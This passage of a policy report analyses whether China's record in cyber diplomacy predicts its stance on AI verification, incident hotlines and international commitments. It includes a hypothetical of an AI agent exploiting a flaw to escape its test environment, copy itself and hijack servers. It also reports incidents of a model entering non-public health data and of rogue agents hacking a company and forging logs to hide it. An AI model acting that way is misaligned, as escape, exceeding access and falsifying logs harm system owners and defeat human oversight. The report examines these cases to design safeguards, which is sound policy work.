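The third step is to check the site. Suppose the company has 10,000 H100s there. Over 90 days they could perform about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so a banned run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would use less than 3 percent of their capacity. Power meters would have to be very accurate to reveal that. A ban starting at 10<sup>26</sup> operations would be far easier to enforce, because a run that size would keep the whole site busy for more than seven months. Negotiators may therefore prefer a high limit, though it would allow more dangerous models.

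The cyber talks contain no direct evidence on site visits. China's complaints about foreign-funded experts and "small circles" suggest it would reject inspectors chosen by American agencies or developers. It might accept inspectors from an international body if it had a say in appointing them.

The last step is a challenge inspection, which one party demands because it suspects a violation. For example, American analysts might notice an undeclared building in Inner Mongolia that uses as much electricity as a data centre. Baker and his co-authors would begin with a request for clarification, then move on to a focused investigation, closer monitoring, a temporary shutdown or partial penalties. China would ask to see the evidence, some of which might come from a spy.

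The cyber record suggests that China would resist challenge inspections most strongly. They start with an accusation, usually rely on secret intelligence and end with a finding against somebody. In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the governing council at first consists only of the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of itself unless the text made such inspections automatic.

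A confirmed violation would raise the question of whether the company or the government was to blame. Baker and his co-authors suggest making the host government responsible for detecting and reporting violations on its territory, so that failing to report one would be a sign of complicity. China would probably oppose this too, since it helped keep similar language on proxies out of the UN's 2025 cyber report.

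### China's arms control record

China's chemical weapons record is more encouraging. Since joining the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, China has declared a small former weapons programme and hosted hundreds of OPCW inspections, some of them at sites where Japan abandoned chemical shells during the Second World War.

China also accepted challenge inspections under the convention, although it had worried that rivals would abuse them. Such an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. An accused state therefore cannot block an inspection by itself, whereas any state can block a decision under the consensus rule China defends in the cyber talks. The inspection rule has had little practical effect, since no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. A 1998 US law also lets the president refuse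 one on national security grounds.

Joining was relatively easy for China because it had no large chemical arsenal and the convention obliged Japan to clean up the abandoned shells. Staying out would also have limited China's trade in certain chemicals. The US State Department still says it cannot certify that China complies fully, because of Chinese research on drugs and toxins that might have military uses.

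The nuclear test ban treaty shows how China bargains over inspections when it cares more about what they might reveal. During the negotiations in the mid-1990s, China objected to countries using data from their own spy satellites and similar sources to justify an inspection, because few countries had them. The treaty allows governments to use this information, but only if they obtained it in ways that respect other states' sovereignty. China also wanted a higher voting threshold for approving inspections, and negotiators settled on 30 of the 51 votes in the executive council. Unlike the chemical convention, the test ban treaty requires a vote in favor before inspectors can be sent.

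China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and hosts monitoring stations that send data to the treaty's organisation in Vienna. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty. In 2020 the State Department complained of activity at China's Lop Nur test site and of interruptions in the data from Chinese stations. The organisation replied that the stations had been transmitting normally since August 2019. China has accepted continuous monitoring by machines more readily than foreign inspectors, who have never visited under the treaty because it is not yet in force.

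China's position on biological weapons is less credible. Governments negotiated from 1995 to 2001 over a protocol to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, and China argued for tighter limits on visits to laboratories. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, saying it would not catch cheats and would endanger commercial and defence secrets. China has called for new talks ever since, with little risk of having to accept inspections, because it could expect Washington to refuse. In July 2021, the World Health Organization proposed auditing laboratories in Wuhan as part of its search for the origin of COVID-19, and China rejected the plan. The audit was part of a health investigation not required by any treaty, but the rejection shows how China responded to a proposed inspection prompted by suspicion.

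China has been most secretive about its nuclear forces. It refused to join American talks with Russia on limiting nuclear weapons, saying its arsenal was far smaller. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear consultations with the United States because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

China's arms control record differs from its cyber record on routine inspections, which it has accepted for decades at declared civilian sites. Its response to accusations and foreign intelligence has been similar in both fields. For AI, much would depend on whether Beijing thought of its data centres as more like chemical plants or missile bases. They are commercial buildings, but China's leaders see AI as central to national power. China is also behind in chips, and weaker parties often use secrecy to protect themselves, as China did with its small nuclear force.

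### What to expect on inspections and monitoring

The AI agreements that China and the United States have reached so far require no verification. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). In November they agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions made with AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). This promise is almost impossible to check because it concerns procedures inside each country's command systems.

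China would probably agree first to joint research on verification methods, perhaps with a small pilot in which each side tests the other's sensors in an ordinary data centre. This would cost little, and the two countries' researchers already work together. The chance of such an official project by the end of 2028 is perhaps one in three. China might also accept declarations that pass through its own government, and common standards for tests that Chinese laboratories run themselves.

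China is much less likely to allow inspectors inside its data centres, with perhaps one chance in twenty that it does so by the end of 2028. It would want inspectors employed by an international body, advance notice of visits, an exemption for military sites, and the same inspections in the United States. It would probably also want better access to chips. To meet these terms, Washington would have to change its policies on chips and global rules, and American AI companies would worry about exposing their own secrets.

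If monitoring comes, China will probably prefer power sensors and network taps that its own engineers can take apart. It would accept chip mechanisms only if it helped design and make them, or could install mechanisms of its own in its own chips. It would reject whistleblower programmes and unsupervised interviews outright.

In talks on challenge inspections, China would first ask that the accuser show its evidence and that everyone agree to the inspection. American negotiators could respond with the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule, which China has already accepted and which lets an inspection proceed unless a large majority objects. That rule needs a council with many members, so the United States would have to accept the kind of broad international body that China says it wants.

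## Incident sharing: contact lists, hotlines and vulnerability reports

In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They already had lines for technical requests, cybercrime, military encounters and calls between presidents, some of them more than 25 years old. China has agreed to such lines fairly readily and has used the technical ones for small matters, but it has often not responded on the political ones when a crisis began.

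| Channel | What it carries | Who answers in China | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links between computer emergency teams | Technical requests, such as disconnecting a server | CNCERT, the national team | Routine |
| UN directory (2024) | Urgent or significant ICT incidents | Officials China names | Regular tests |
| Cybercrime hotline (2016) | Hacking cases and requests for help | Ministry of Public Security | No publicly known use in a crisis |
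| Leaders' hotline (1998) | Calls between presidents | The leadership's staff | No answer in 1999 or 2001 |
| Defence line (2008) | Calls between defence chiefs and senior officers | Defence ministry | Scheduled calls; silent in 2022 and 2023 |
| AI incident channel (agreed 2026) | Serious AI incidents, so far undefined | Not announced | None known |

### Computer emergency teams and the UN directory

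National computer emergency response teams help contain attacks on their countries' networks. China's team, CNCERT, works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and has more than 270 partner organisations in about 80 countries. A foreign team might send CNCERT the address of a Chinese server that is spreading malware and ask it to get the server disconnected.

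CNCERT seems to answer foreign requests for help with incidents. In June 2013, a few months after Mandiant traced years of hacking to the Chinese army, CNCERT's director told China Daily that his team had received 32 cases from the United States since January. He said it had dealt promptly with all but a few, which lacked sufficient proof. This was China's own count, but it is plausible, since Beijing loses little and admits nothing by disconnecting a criminal's server. The Chinese, Japanese and South Korean response teams also signed a cooperation agreement in 2011 and kept meeting through years of disputes over islands and wartime history.

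However, CNCERT also publishes accusations. In December 2024 it blamed American intelligence agencies for hacking two Chinese technology companies, and it later supplied the technical case for a similar accusation about China's national time service. CISA, its American counterpart, publishes accusations against China. Each therefore has reason to wonder whether a request for help will give the other material for its next public report.

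The UN directory offers a similar service to every government. Each state can list a diplomat and a technical official, and more than 110 states had named at least one contact by 2025. China joined the consensus that created the directory, which requires requests to be factual. That is close to what China asks of governments that accuse it. Only governments can see the entries, so outsiders cannot check whom China has listed or how quickly its contacts answer the secretariat's tests. A reply to a test message shows that someone reads the inbox, but not that this person is authorized to discuss a real intrusion.

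### The cybercrime hotline

Obama and Xi promised a hotline in 2015 alongside their pledge on commercial espionage, and it opened almost a year later, in August 2016. American and Chinese ministers met three times between December 2015 and December 2016 to oversee it. They agreed on how to ask each other for help with investigations, and their officials talked through a hypothetical attack.

One case discussed at the first meeting was the theft of American personnel files, which Washington regarded as Chinese espionage. China did respond to the complaint, but Xinhua reported afterwards that investigators had found the theft to be an ordinary crime rather than a state operation.

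In 2017 the Trump administration moved the subject into a wider dialogue on law enforcement and cybersecurity. The two governments met in October and promised to keep using the hotline, but the dialogue did not meet again during Trump's first term. Relations were deteriorating over trade and hacking, and it is hard to say which side let it lapse.

In October 2016, the United States used a hotline with Russia, similar to its hotline with China, to warn against interference in the American election. Russia received the message, but it did not resolve the dispute. No comparable use of the hotline with China is publicly known.

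### The lines that went unanswered

Calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered the first two times it was tested, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001, according to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. President Jiang Zemin took a call from President Clinton a week after the bombing. The post, by Elmgren and Koh, previews research by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank.

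The defence line is slow because a caller has to give 48 hours' notice. China never formally suspended it, but Elmgren and Koh note that China left it dormant when Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, and during the dispute over a Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in early 2023. After an American fighter shot down the balloon, the US defence secretary asked for a call, but the Chinese defence ministry declined, saying that the shooting had not created a proper atmosphere for talks.

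China may leave hotline calls unanswered as a punishment. Chinese strategists have also argued that safety arrangements reward American ships and aircraft for operating close to China, as a seat belt might encourage a reckless driver. Another possible explanation for the silence is that no Chinese official can safely speak to a foreign government until the leadership has settled on its account of events. If silence is a punishment, an AI line should work whenever relations are good, but if officials are waiting for the leadership, it would be slow in any serious incident, even when relations are good.

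The balloon is the closest of these cases to an AI accident, because China said it had lost control of something that was now in another country. China gave no warning. American officials raised the balloon with Chinese diplomats on 1 February 2023, and the Pentagon announced it on 2 February. China acknowledged it publicly on 3 February and expressed regret for what it called a weather airship blown off course. Software that can copy itself could spread far during a two-day delay like this one.

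China is better at giving notice of events it has planned. In September 2024 it notified the United States before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific, and it has had an agreement with Russia on launch notices since 2009. Before a planned launch, the leadership has time to approve the message. The Chinese and American militaries intend to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

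### The 48-hour rule on software flaws

Since September 2021, companies that supply software and network equipment in China have had to report any security flaw in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. With few exceptions, the rules also bar anyone from publishing a flaw before the maker has fixed it, or from giving unpublished details to a foreign organisation or person other than the maker.

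In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company found Log4Shell, a flaw in free software used in a vast number of programs. The engineer reported it to the American foundation that maintains the software, which security researchers normally consider the correct thing to do. In December the ministry suspended the company from an information-sharing partnership for six months because it had not promptly told the ministry as well.

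In *Sleight of Hand* (2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the industry ministry shares the reports with CNCERT, which shares them with outside partners. These include a body belonging to the Ministry of State Security and a security company that has worked with the army.

This is good evidence that the spies can see the flaws, but the evidence that they use them is weaker. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that Chinese groups' growing use of previously unknown flaws probably reflected the rule's first full year in effect. But Chinese hackers were also getting better at finding flaws on their own, and no publicly known attack has been traced to a particular report. The ministry also has other sources, including its own national database of flaws.

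The rule already makes foreign companies share less with China. After the SharePoint attacks of July 2025, Microsoft investigated whether the early warnings it gives security firms had leaked. The next month it limited what it sends to companies in China and other countries that require them to report flaws to the government.

### How the rule fits the UN norm

China can argue that it goes further than norm (j), because it requires companies to report vulnerabilities instead of just encouraging them to do so, makes them fix their products, and discourages researchers from publishing flaws that criminals could use.

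The American government also keeps some flaws secret. An interagency committee decides which ones to disclose. The NSA kept a Windows flaw secret for years before someone stole its hacking tool for that flaw and others used the tool in the 2017 WannaCry ransomware outbreak. But American law does not require Microsoft to report every flaw it finds in its own products to the government. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires companies to report flaws early, but only those that attackers are already exploiting, so governments learn little that criminals don't already know.

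The Chinese rule therefore fits the norm's wording but works against its purpose of getting flaws fixed before anybody exploits them. The UN experts' 2021 guidance suggested that states adopt impartial rules for handling vulnerabilities and consider legal protection for researchers. Rules that give an intelligence ministry access to unfixed flaws are hard to call impartial, and Alibaba's suspension penalized a researcher's employer rather than protecting it.

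### Reporting deadlines inside China

China also has strict deadlines for reporting incidents, which came into force on 1 November 2025. They apply to all but the lowest of four grades of incident. The grade depends on factors such as how long a service was down, how many people's data leaked and how much money was lost.

Operators of critical infrastructure must report to their regulator and the police within an hour, and the regulator must then pass on more serious cases within 30 minutes. Most other companies have four hours to tell the provincial office of the CAC, which has another hour to inform Beijing of a major incident. These deadlines are much shorter than the three days European privacy law allows for reporting a data leak.

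Elmgren and Koh point out that China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. In principle, Beijing could learn of a serious AI accident within hours and would have a plan for handling it at home. But the severity grades mainly measure harm inside China, and the reporting deadlines do not require officials to notify foreign governments.

### From Geneva to the incident channel

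American and Chinese officials first held talks devoted to AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the AI talks didn't resume for two years. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to start a new dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists, and might begin within four to eight weeks, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

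It began about four months later. CCTV News reported that Bessent and He Lifeng, the vice premier who runs China's trade talks, discussed AI in New York in September as part of the eighth round of trade consultations. A few days later Xi visited Washington, and each government published its own version of what the leaders had agreed.

ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both the American and Chinese texts, which are nearly identical in substance. Both include a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, which is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not just for systems smarter than people. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The next exchange is due "by" November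 in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese one.

The more important gap is that the American text does not define an incident, as Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear what sort of notice each side would give the other. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that the dialogue must not drift towards global governance.

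A more detailed Chinese agenda appeared in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. People involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side had told the account that the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November. The account expected them to define a major risk and decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information. It also wanted constraints on a government that failed to report. These measures go well beyond anything China has accepted in the cyber talks, where contact lists are voluntary. But the post is commentary, not an official proposal, and China could expect American laboratories to have more accidents that become public.

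Nobody has announced who in Beijing would answer a hotline call. When a reporter asked at a Foreign Ministry press conference on 8 October when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend, the spokesperson, Mao Ning, said to ask the "competent department". He Lifeng's trade team is one candidate, because China's commerce ministry said follow-up would stay under the trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

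That arrangement puts Xi's main economic negotiator in charge, which should help produce decisions. But it also ties AI safety to a trade relationship that often breaks down. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the September summit extended the trade truce by only two months.

### Whether the November exchange took place

In October the two governments were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). On 10 November Bessent said in New York that the meeting would advance the dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in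 command, and said they had agreed to set up a direct line for serious incidents.

A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had still not disclosed who would staff the channel, which incidents would trigger a warning, what the recipient should do next, or when the exchange would take place.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November, and the next day Bessent called their understanding on military AI an important achievement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions neither a session of the AI dialogue nor the incident channel. The leaders clearly talked about AI, but it is not established that the officials' exchange took place or that the channel is working. Officials could have met without publicity.

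China's decision to go ahead with that month's summit is mildly encouraging. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. China had cancelled talks in 2022, but over something it cared about more.

### A Chinese model on foreign servers

Imagine a company in Shanghai is testing an AI agent at midnight on a Friday, 11 on Friday morning in Washington. The agent finds an unknown flaw in American software, uses it to leave the test environment, and copies itself onto a cloud company's servers in Virginia. From there it starts breaking into other machines to get more computing power.

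Within an hour the engineers notice and shut down the original, but the copies keep running. A warning would help most at this point. The engineers know how the agent behaves, which passwords it had, what its files look like, and that the incident was an accident.

The company then has to decide whether the four-hour deadline applies. It has lost no Chinese customers' data, and no Chinese service is down. Its lawyers could reasonably conclude that the rules do not clearly cover damage in Virginia, and its managers would have good reason to hope the lawyers are right. If the company reports anyway at 4 a.m., out of caution, and the Shanghai office of the CAC considers the incident major, Beijing knows by 5 a.m. on Saturday.

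By then it is 4 p.m. in Washington, and the cloud company has probably noticed an intruder using an unknown flaw and hijacked machines, with a trail leading to China. American investigators have spent years studying Chinese state hacking that fits this description, so they would probably suspect the Chinese state again.

American officials could ask China through several channels. CISA could write to CNCERT, which would probably reply first, but mostly about servers in China that are no longer the problem. A diplomat could use the UN directory, but the Chinese counterpart could ignore the message. If the Pentagon requested a call at noon on Saturday, Beijing time, the 48 hours' notice would run until noon on Monday. The new AI channel would be the right one if someone was on duty and had permission to answer.

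In Beijing, the CAC would have to consult the Foreign Ministry, the security ministries and probably He Lifeng's office. If China acted as it did over the balloon in 2023, it would say little until the story was public, then call it an accident. Investigators might well believe that explanation on Saturday morning, but they would be more suspicious after two days of silence.

Chinese law also limits what the Shanghai company can say about the software flaw. The company didn't make the software, so the 48-hour reporting duty does not fall on it directly, but after what happened to Alibaba it would be unwise to keep the flaw from the industry ministry. It is allowed to tell the American maker, but not to give the unpublished details to CISA or to the cloud company, unless the cloud company is the maker. The people who understand the attack best would therefore break Chinese law if they fully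 explained it to the victims. The flaw could also reach the Ministry of State Security before anyone has fixed it, which would make an accident look even more deliberate.

China would have similar questions about an American model. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. Australia is an American ally, but if the service had been Chinese, Beijing would have been just as likely to suspect an intelligence operation, and OpenAI's lawyers would have hesitated too.

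### Designs for the channel

Elmgren and Koh propose a deliberately modest hotline that would be bilateral and voluntary, carry only technical facts, and cover dangers both countries share, such as malfunctions, stolen models and misuse by criminals. Civilian agencies would run it. The United States could use the State Department, with technical support from CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, and China could use the Foreign Ministry and the CAC. Frequent routine messages would keep the hotline working.

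The proposal defines an incident narrowly, as a discrete event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. The Shanghai agent might not meet that definition in its first hour, when a warning would be most useful. Because the proposal has three tiers of use, negotiators could add a lower threshold for a brief early notice without calling every odd event an emergency.

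They would also send incidents that are clearly adversarial and attributed to a state to other channels. This suits China, which dislikes accusations, and it would keep the line from filling up with complaints about Volt Typhoon. But it is a problem when nobody yet knows whether a government is responsible. An American official who suspected the Chinese state might avoid the line even if the suspicion was wrong. It would be better to let either side ask about any incident, but not make accusations, on the line.

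An AI hotline run by civilian agencies might be less exposed than a military one, but China could still suspend it over Taiwan. After Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, China announced eight countermeasures. Three cancelled military talks, and the other five suspended civilian cooperation on migrants, legal assistance, cross-border crime, drugs and climate change. Some of that cooperation has since recovered, and the September 2026 summit text includes praise for joint drug cases.

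Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, another IAPS proposal, calls for a larger arrangement, a standing dialogue that would define AI risks, exchange information regularly, set procedures for warnings and review incidents afterwards. The dialogue would have subgroups for technical officials, companies and cybersecurity, on both the civilian and military sides.

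Godek and Elmgren's model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which the American and Chinese militaries meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. They conclude that the two countries can keep such talks going if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something from them. The maritime talks have lasted, with interruptions. China failed to attend a scheduled meeting in December 2020 and cancelled another in 2022, and the talks resumed in April 2024. The talks didn't prevent the 2001 collision between American and Chinese military aircraft, though the two sides used a special meeting that September to discuss it. They also didn't prevent the more than 180 dangerous Chinese intercepts of American aircraft that the Pentagon counted over two years up to late 2023.

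The maritime talks are therefore a fairly good model for agreeing on definitions and reviewing accidents, but a poor one for urgent warnings, which need people on duty at night.

Chinese experts want much the same functions. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, quoted in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, suggests joint or parallel exercises on AI accidents and warns that one side could mistake a malfunction for an attack. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanging incident reports and testing methods, but she opposes rules written only by the United States and doesn't want AI governance to become a closed club. On the American side, Christopher LaRoche gives the same warning as Xiao in an article summarised by EconoTimes. This agreement makes it more likely that the channel will exist, even if few of these experts would be responsible for answering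 it.

The most useful addition would be a warning message that officials are authorised in advance to send. The two governments could agree on a short form giving the time of the incident, the type of system, how to recognise it and a contact for technical questions, with no explanation or admission of fault. A duty officer could send it without waiting for the leadership, much as China could announce a missile launch it had already approved. China would also have to exempt these warnings from its ban on sharing unpublished flaws with foreigners.

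### What to expect

China will probably name contacts for the AI channel, agree on a list of risks and answer test messages. The chance that both governments publicly confirm a working channel by the end of 2027 is perhaps two in three. The main danger to the channel is a collapse of the trade truce, because the AI dialogue currently depends on the trade talks.

China would probably use the hotline first to ask about American accidents, and would answer narrow technical questions about its own. It is much less likely to volunteer bad news. If a Chinese model escaped and nobody abroad had noticed, the chance of a warning within 24 hours is perhaps one in ten. Once the problem was visible abroad, the chance of some reply within a day would be closer to one in two, and China would probably call the incident an accident and leave out any unfixed software flaw.

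China would probably stop answering the hotline during a confrontation over Taiwan, without formally closing it. American officials should expect this and keep other routes open, such as contacts between the two countries' emergency teams and between AI companies. Messages between engineers need less political approval, although Chinese law would have to allow engineers in China to send them.

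## How well the cyber record predicts conduct on AI

China's cyber record is a good guide to its conduct on AI only if Beijing has similar reasons to act in both fields, and those reasons differ in several ways. But other governments have asked China to join at least eleven AI commitments since 2023, so its answers can be compared with what the cyber record would suggest.

### Why the comparison may mislead

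Hacking mostly benefits the state that does it. China's hackers stole documents and passwords, and the people harmed were foreigners, but an AI accident can hurt the country that causes it. If an AI agent escaped from a laboratory in Hangzhou, its first victims might well be Chinese, so Beijing would have a reason to restrain Chinese developers even if other countries weren't monitoring them.

In a July 2026 accident, nearly 700 rogue agents built on OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, and forged logs to hide what they had done, according to TNW's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*. Xiao (2026) adds in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that an open-source Chinese model helped contain the attack.

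Self-interest restrains a government only if it believes it is exposed to AI risks. TNW reports that American delegates warned senior Chinese officials not to rely on the Great Firewall, China's internet censorship system, for protection against those risks. One person familiar with the talks thought the leadership was "overly confident" in the firewall. But China's internet regulator has warned of "extreme AI loss of control risks", and Xi devoted one of the four parts of his July speech in Shanghai to AI safety. The self-interest argument also covers only accidents and misuse by criminals, because a government that deliberately uses AI against a rival keeps the benefits, as it does with hacking.

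Frontier AI also needs thousands of chips, which outsiders can count, so cheating should be riskier than it is in cyberspace. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market American think tank R Street, disagrees. It argues that no count of a model's parameters tracks its abilities, and that AI has no equivalent of the warship tonnage that the Washington Naval Treaty limited in 1922.

R Street is right that parameters are a poor substitute for tonnage, but chips are a better one, though still imperfect. Tonnage was also an imperfect measure, since Japan understated the size of some of its cruisers in the 1930s. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to evade checks, but expects verification to be much easier if only the most capable systems matter. AI therefore differs a lot from cyberspace when the agreement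 is a cap on giant training runs, but only a little when it is a rule about how an army uses a finished model.

China is a peer of the United States in hacking but trails it in computing power, and American export controls are meant to keep it behind. A weaker party sometimes wants limits more than a stronger one does, which is how Lewis explained Russia's 1998 request for a cyber treaty. A flat cap on training would bind American laboratories first, yet China has not proposed one, probably because it expects to catch up.

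Da Wei of Tsinghua University, whose essay TNW summarises, thinks Beijing now sees itself as an equal and worries less about American containment. He expects this confidence to produce restraint. TNW concludes instead that a China which thinks it is winning has less reason to give up leverage for a monitoring deal it never asked for.

The export controls also give Washington something to trade, which it never had in the UN cyber talks, though its current offer has attracted few buyers. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) cites a report that the US Commerce Department had let about ten Chinese companies buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each. Nvidia had delivered none by late May.

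The US government required a share of the revenue and testing on American soil, which made China worry about tampering. China also had an alternative, since Chinese-made AI chips made up more than 41 percent of domestic shipments in 2025. In November Bessent still described a "paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne. Washington would probably have to offer much better chips to get a concession on inspections.

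Finally, few companies can build frontier models, whereas thousands of officials, contractors and criminals can hack. Beijing could summon the head of every Chinese frontier developer to one meeting. It would therefore find a promise about training models easier to keep than one about hacking, and would have less excuse for breaking it.

The same is not true of a promise about who may use the models. As MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) point out in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, Chinese developers release almost all of their models for anyone to download. Bessent wants the talks to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, which conflicts directly with this way of competing. The cyber record offers no close parallel to that conflict.

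### Why it may hold anyway

Many of the same diplomats handle both subjects. Fu Cong represented China in the expert group that wrote the 11 cyber norms and, as its UN ambassador in 2024, introduced its resolution on AI capacity-building. The Foreign Ministry's arms control department covers military AI. The main exception is the bilateral AI dialogue with the US, which China has tied to its trade talks. Trade officials probably care more about chips than about doctrines of sovereignty, so the cyber record should predict China's behaviour at the UN better than its behaviour in talks with Bessent.

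China's principles on military AI also resemble those it has promoted in cyber talks. Li Chijiang, the arms control department's deputy director-general, spoke at a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that he asked countries to stop seeking absolute military advantage, support the UN's role and build rules on "broad consensus". He also asked them to comply with international humanitarian law, which China's cyber diplomats have been reluctant to discuss in detail. China may find the law easier to discuss in AI talks because there is little dispute that it covers battlefield weapons, including those aimed by software.

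The rivalry between the United States and China is the same as it was in the cyber talks, and it may be getting worse. Each government now makes the accusations about the other's AI products that it used to make about the other's routers and chips. Xiao lists some of the moves from 2026. Bessent floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies over claims that they had copied capabilities from American models, and Washington restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned the model internally.

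The two subjects are also merging. AI-directed cyberattacks topped the American list for the September summit, according to a Nikkei report described by TNW. In November Bessent said that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks. A ban on using AI agents to attack power grids would apply norm (f) to a new tool, and China would bring the same habits to it, including silence about pre-positioning. Xiao suggests that the two governments name protected kinds of infrastructure and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled operations. Such a list would improve on norm (f) if it named acts that investigators can observe, such as planting hidden access.

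The comparison is therefore strongest for AI-enabled hacking and for diplomacy at the UN. It is weakest for a cap on AI training that inspectors could check by counting chips, because China has never faced a similar choice in cyberspace.

### The AI commitments put to China

Stanford FSI's *Big Frameworks Won't Fix AI's Global Governance Gaps* cites the cyber talks as a warning that negotiations can be too slow, because hackers attacked power grids and nuclear facilities while the talks were still going on. Governments have been much quicker to sign texts on AI. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, China, the United States, 26 other countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm.

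The table lists the main commitments in order. REAIM is a series of summits on the responsible use of AI in the military.

| Commitment | China joined? | US joined? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Yes | Yes | More detailed REAIM texts in 2024 and 2026 |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | An international network of AI safety institutes, founded in 2024 without China |
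| Ministers' statement, Seoul AI summit, May 2024 | No, though it took part | Yes | Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, signed separate company pledges |
| REAIM blueprint for action, Seoul, September 2024 | No | Yes | China accepted a narrower point on nuclear weapons two months later |
| Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Yes, in both governments' texts | Yes | No further AI talks until 2026 |
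| Statement of the Paris AI summit, February 2025 | Yes | No | No specific duties to carry out |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | No | No | 35 of 85 participating states signed |
| Declaration of the New Delhi AI summit, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | No specific duties to carry out |
| G20 Carolina Principles, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Washington had asked the G20 to write no AI rules |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Yes, in both governments' texts | Yes | Staffing and thresholds still undisclosed in mid-November |
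| Human involvement in military decisions made with AI, November 2026 | Only in the American account | Yes | Neither side has explained how it would work |

China joined five of the eight multilateral texts and the United States joined six, so neither was much more cooperative than the other. Each of the three texts China refused went further than an earlier one it had joined. The Seoul ministers' statement added to Bletchley a commitment by governments to work on thresholds for severe AI risks. The later REAIM texts were more specific about military practice than the 2023 one, which China had endorsed.

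The most informative case is the 2024 REAIM blueprint, which included a passage on keeping humans in control of all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. China declined to endorse the blueprint in September, but in November Xi and Biden affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", a shorter and narrower phrase. A Reuters report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser quotes the White House text and notes that China's official summary echoed it.

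A bilateral text suited China because the United States made the same promise and China could negotiate the wording. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) says even this took a year of "grinding diplomacy". The statement covers the final decision to use nuclear weapons but still allows AI to sort radar warnings or suggest targets. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University writes in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. He proposes that the two sides go through the deployment and decision process step by step and agree on red lines.

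### Two accounts of Shenzhen

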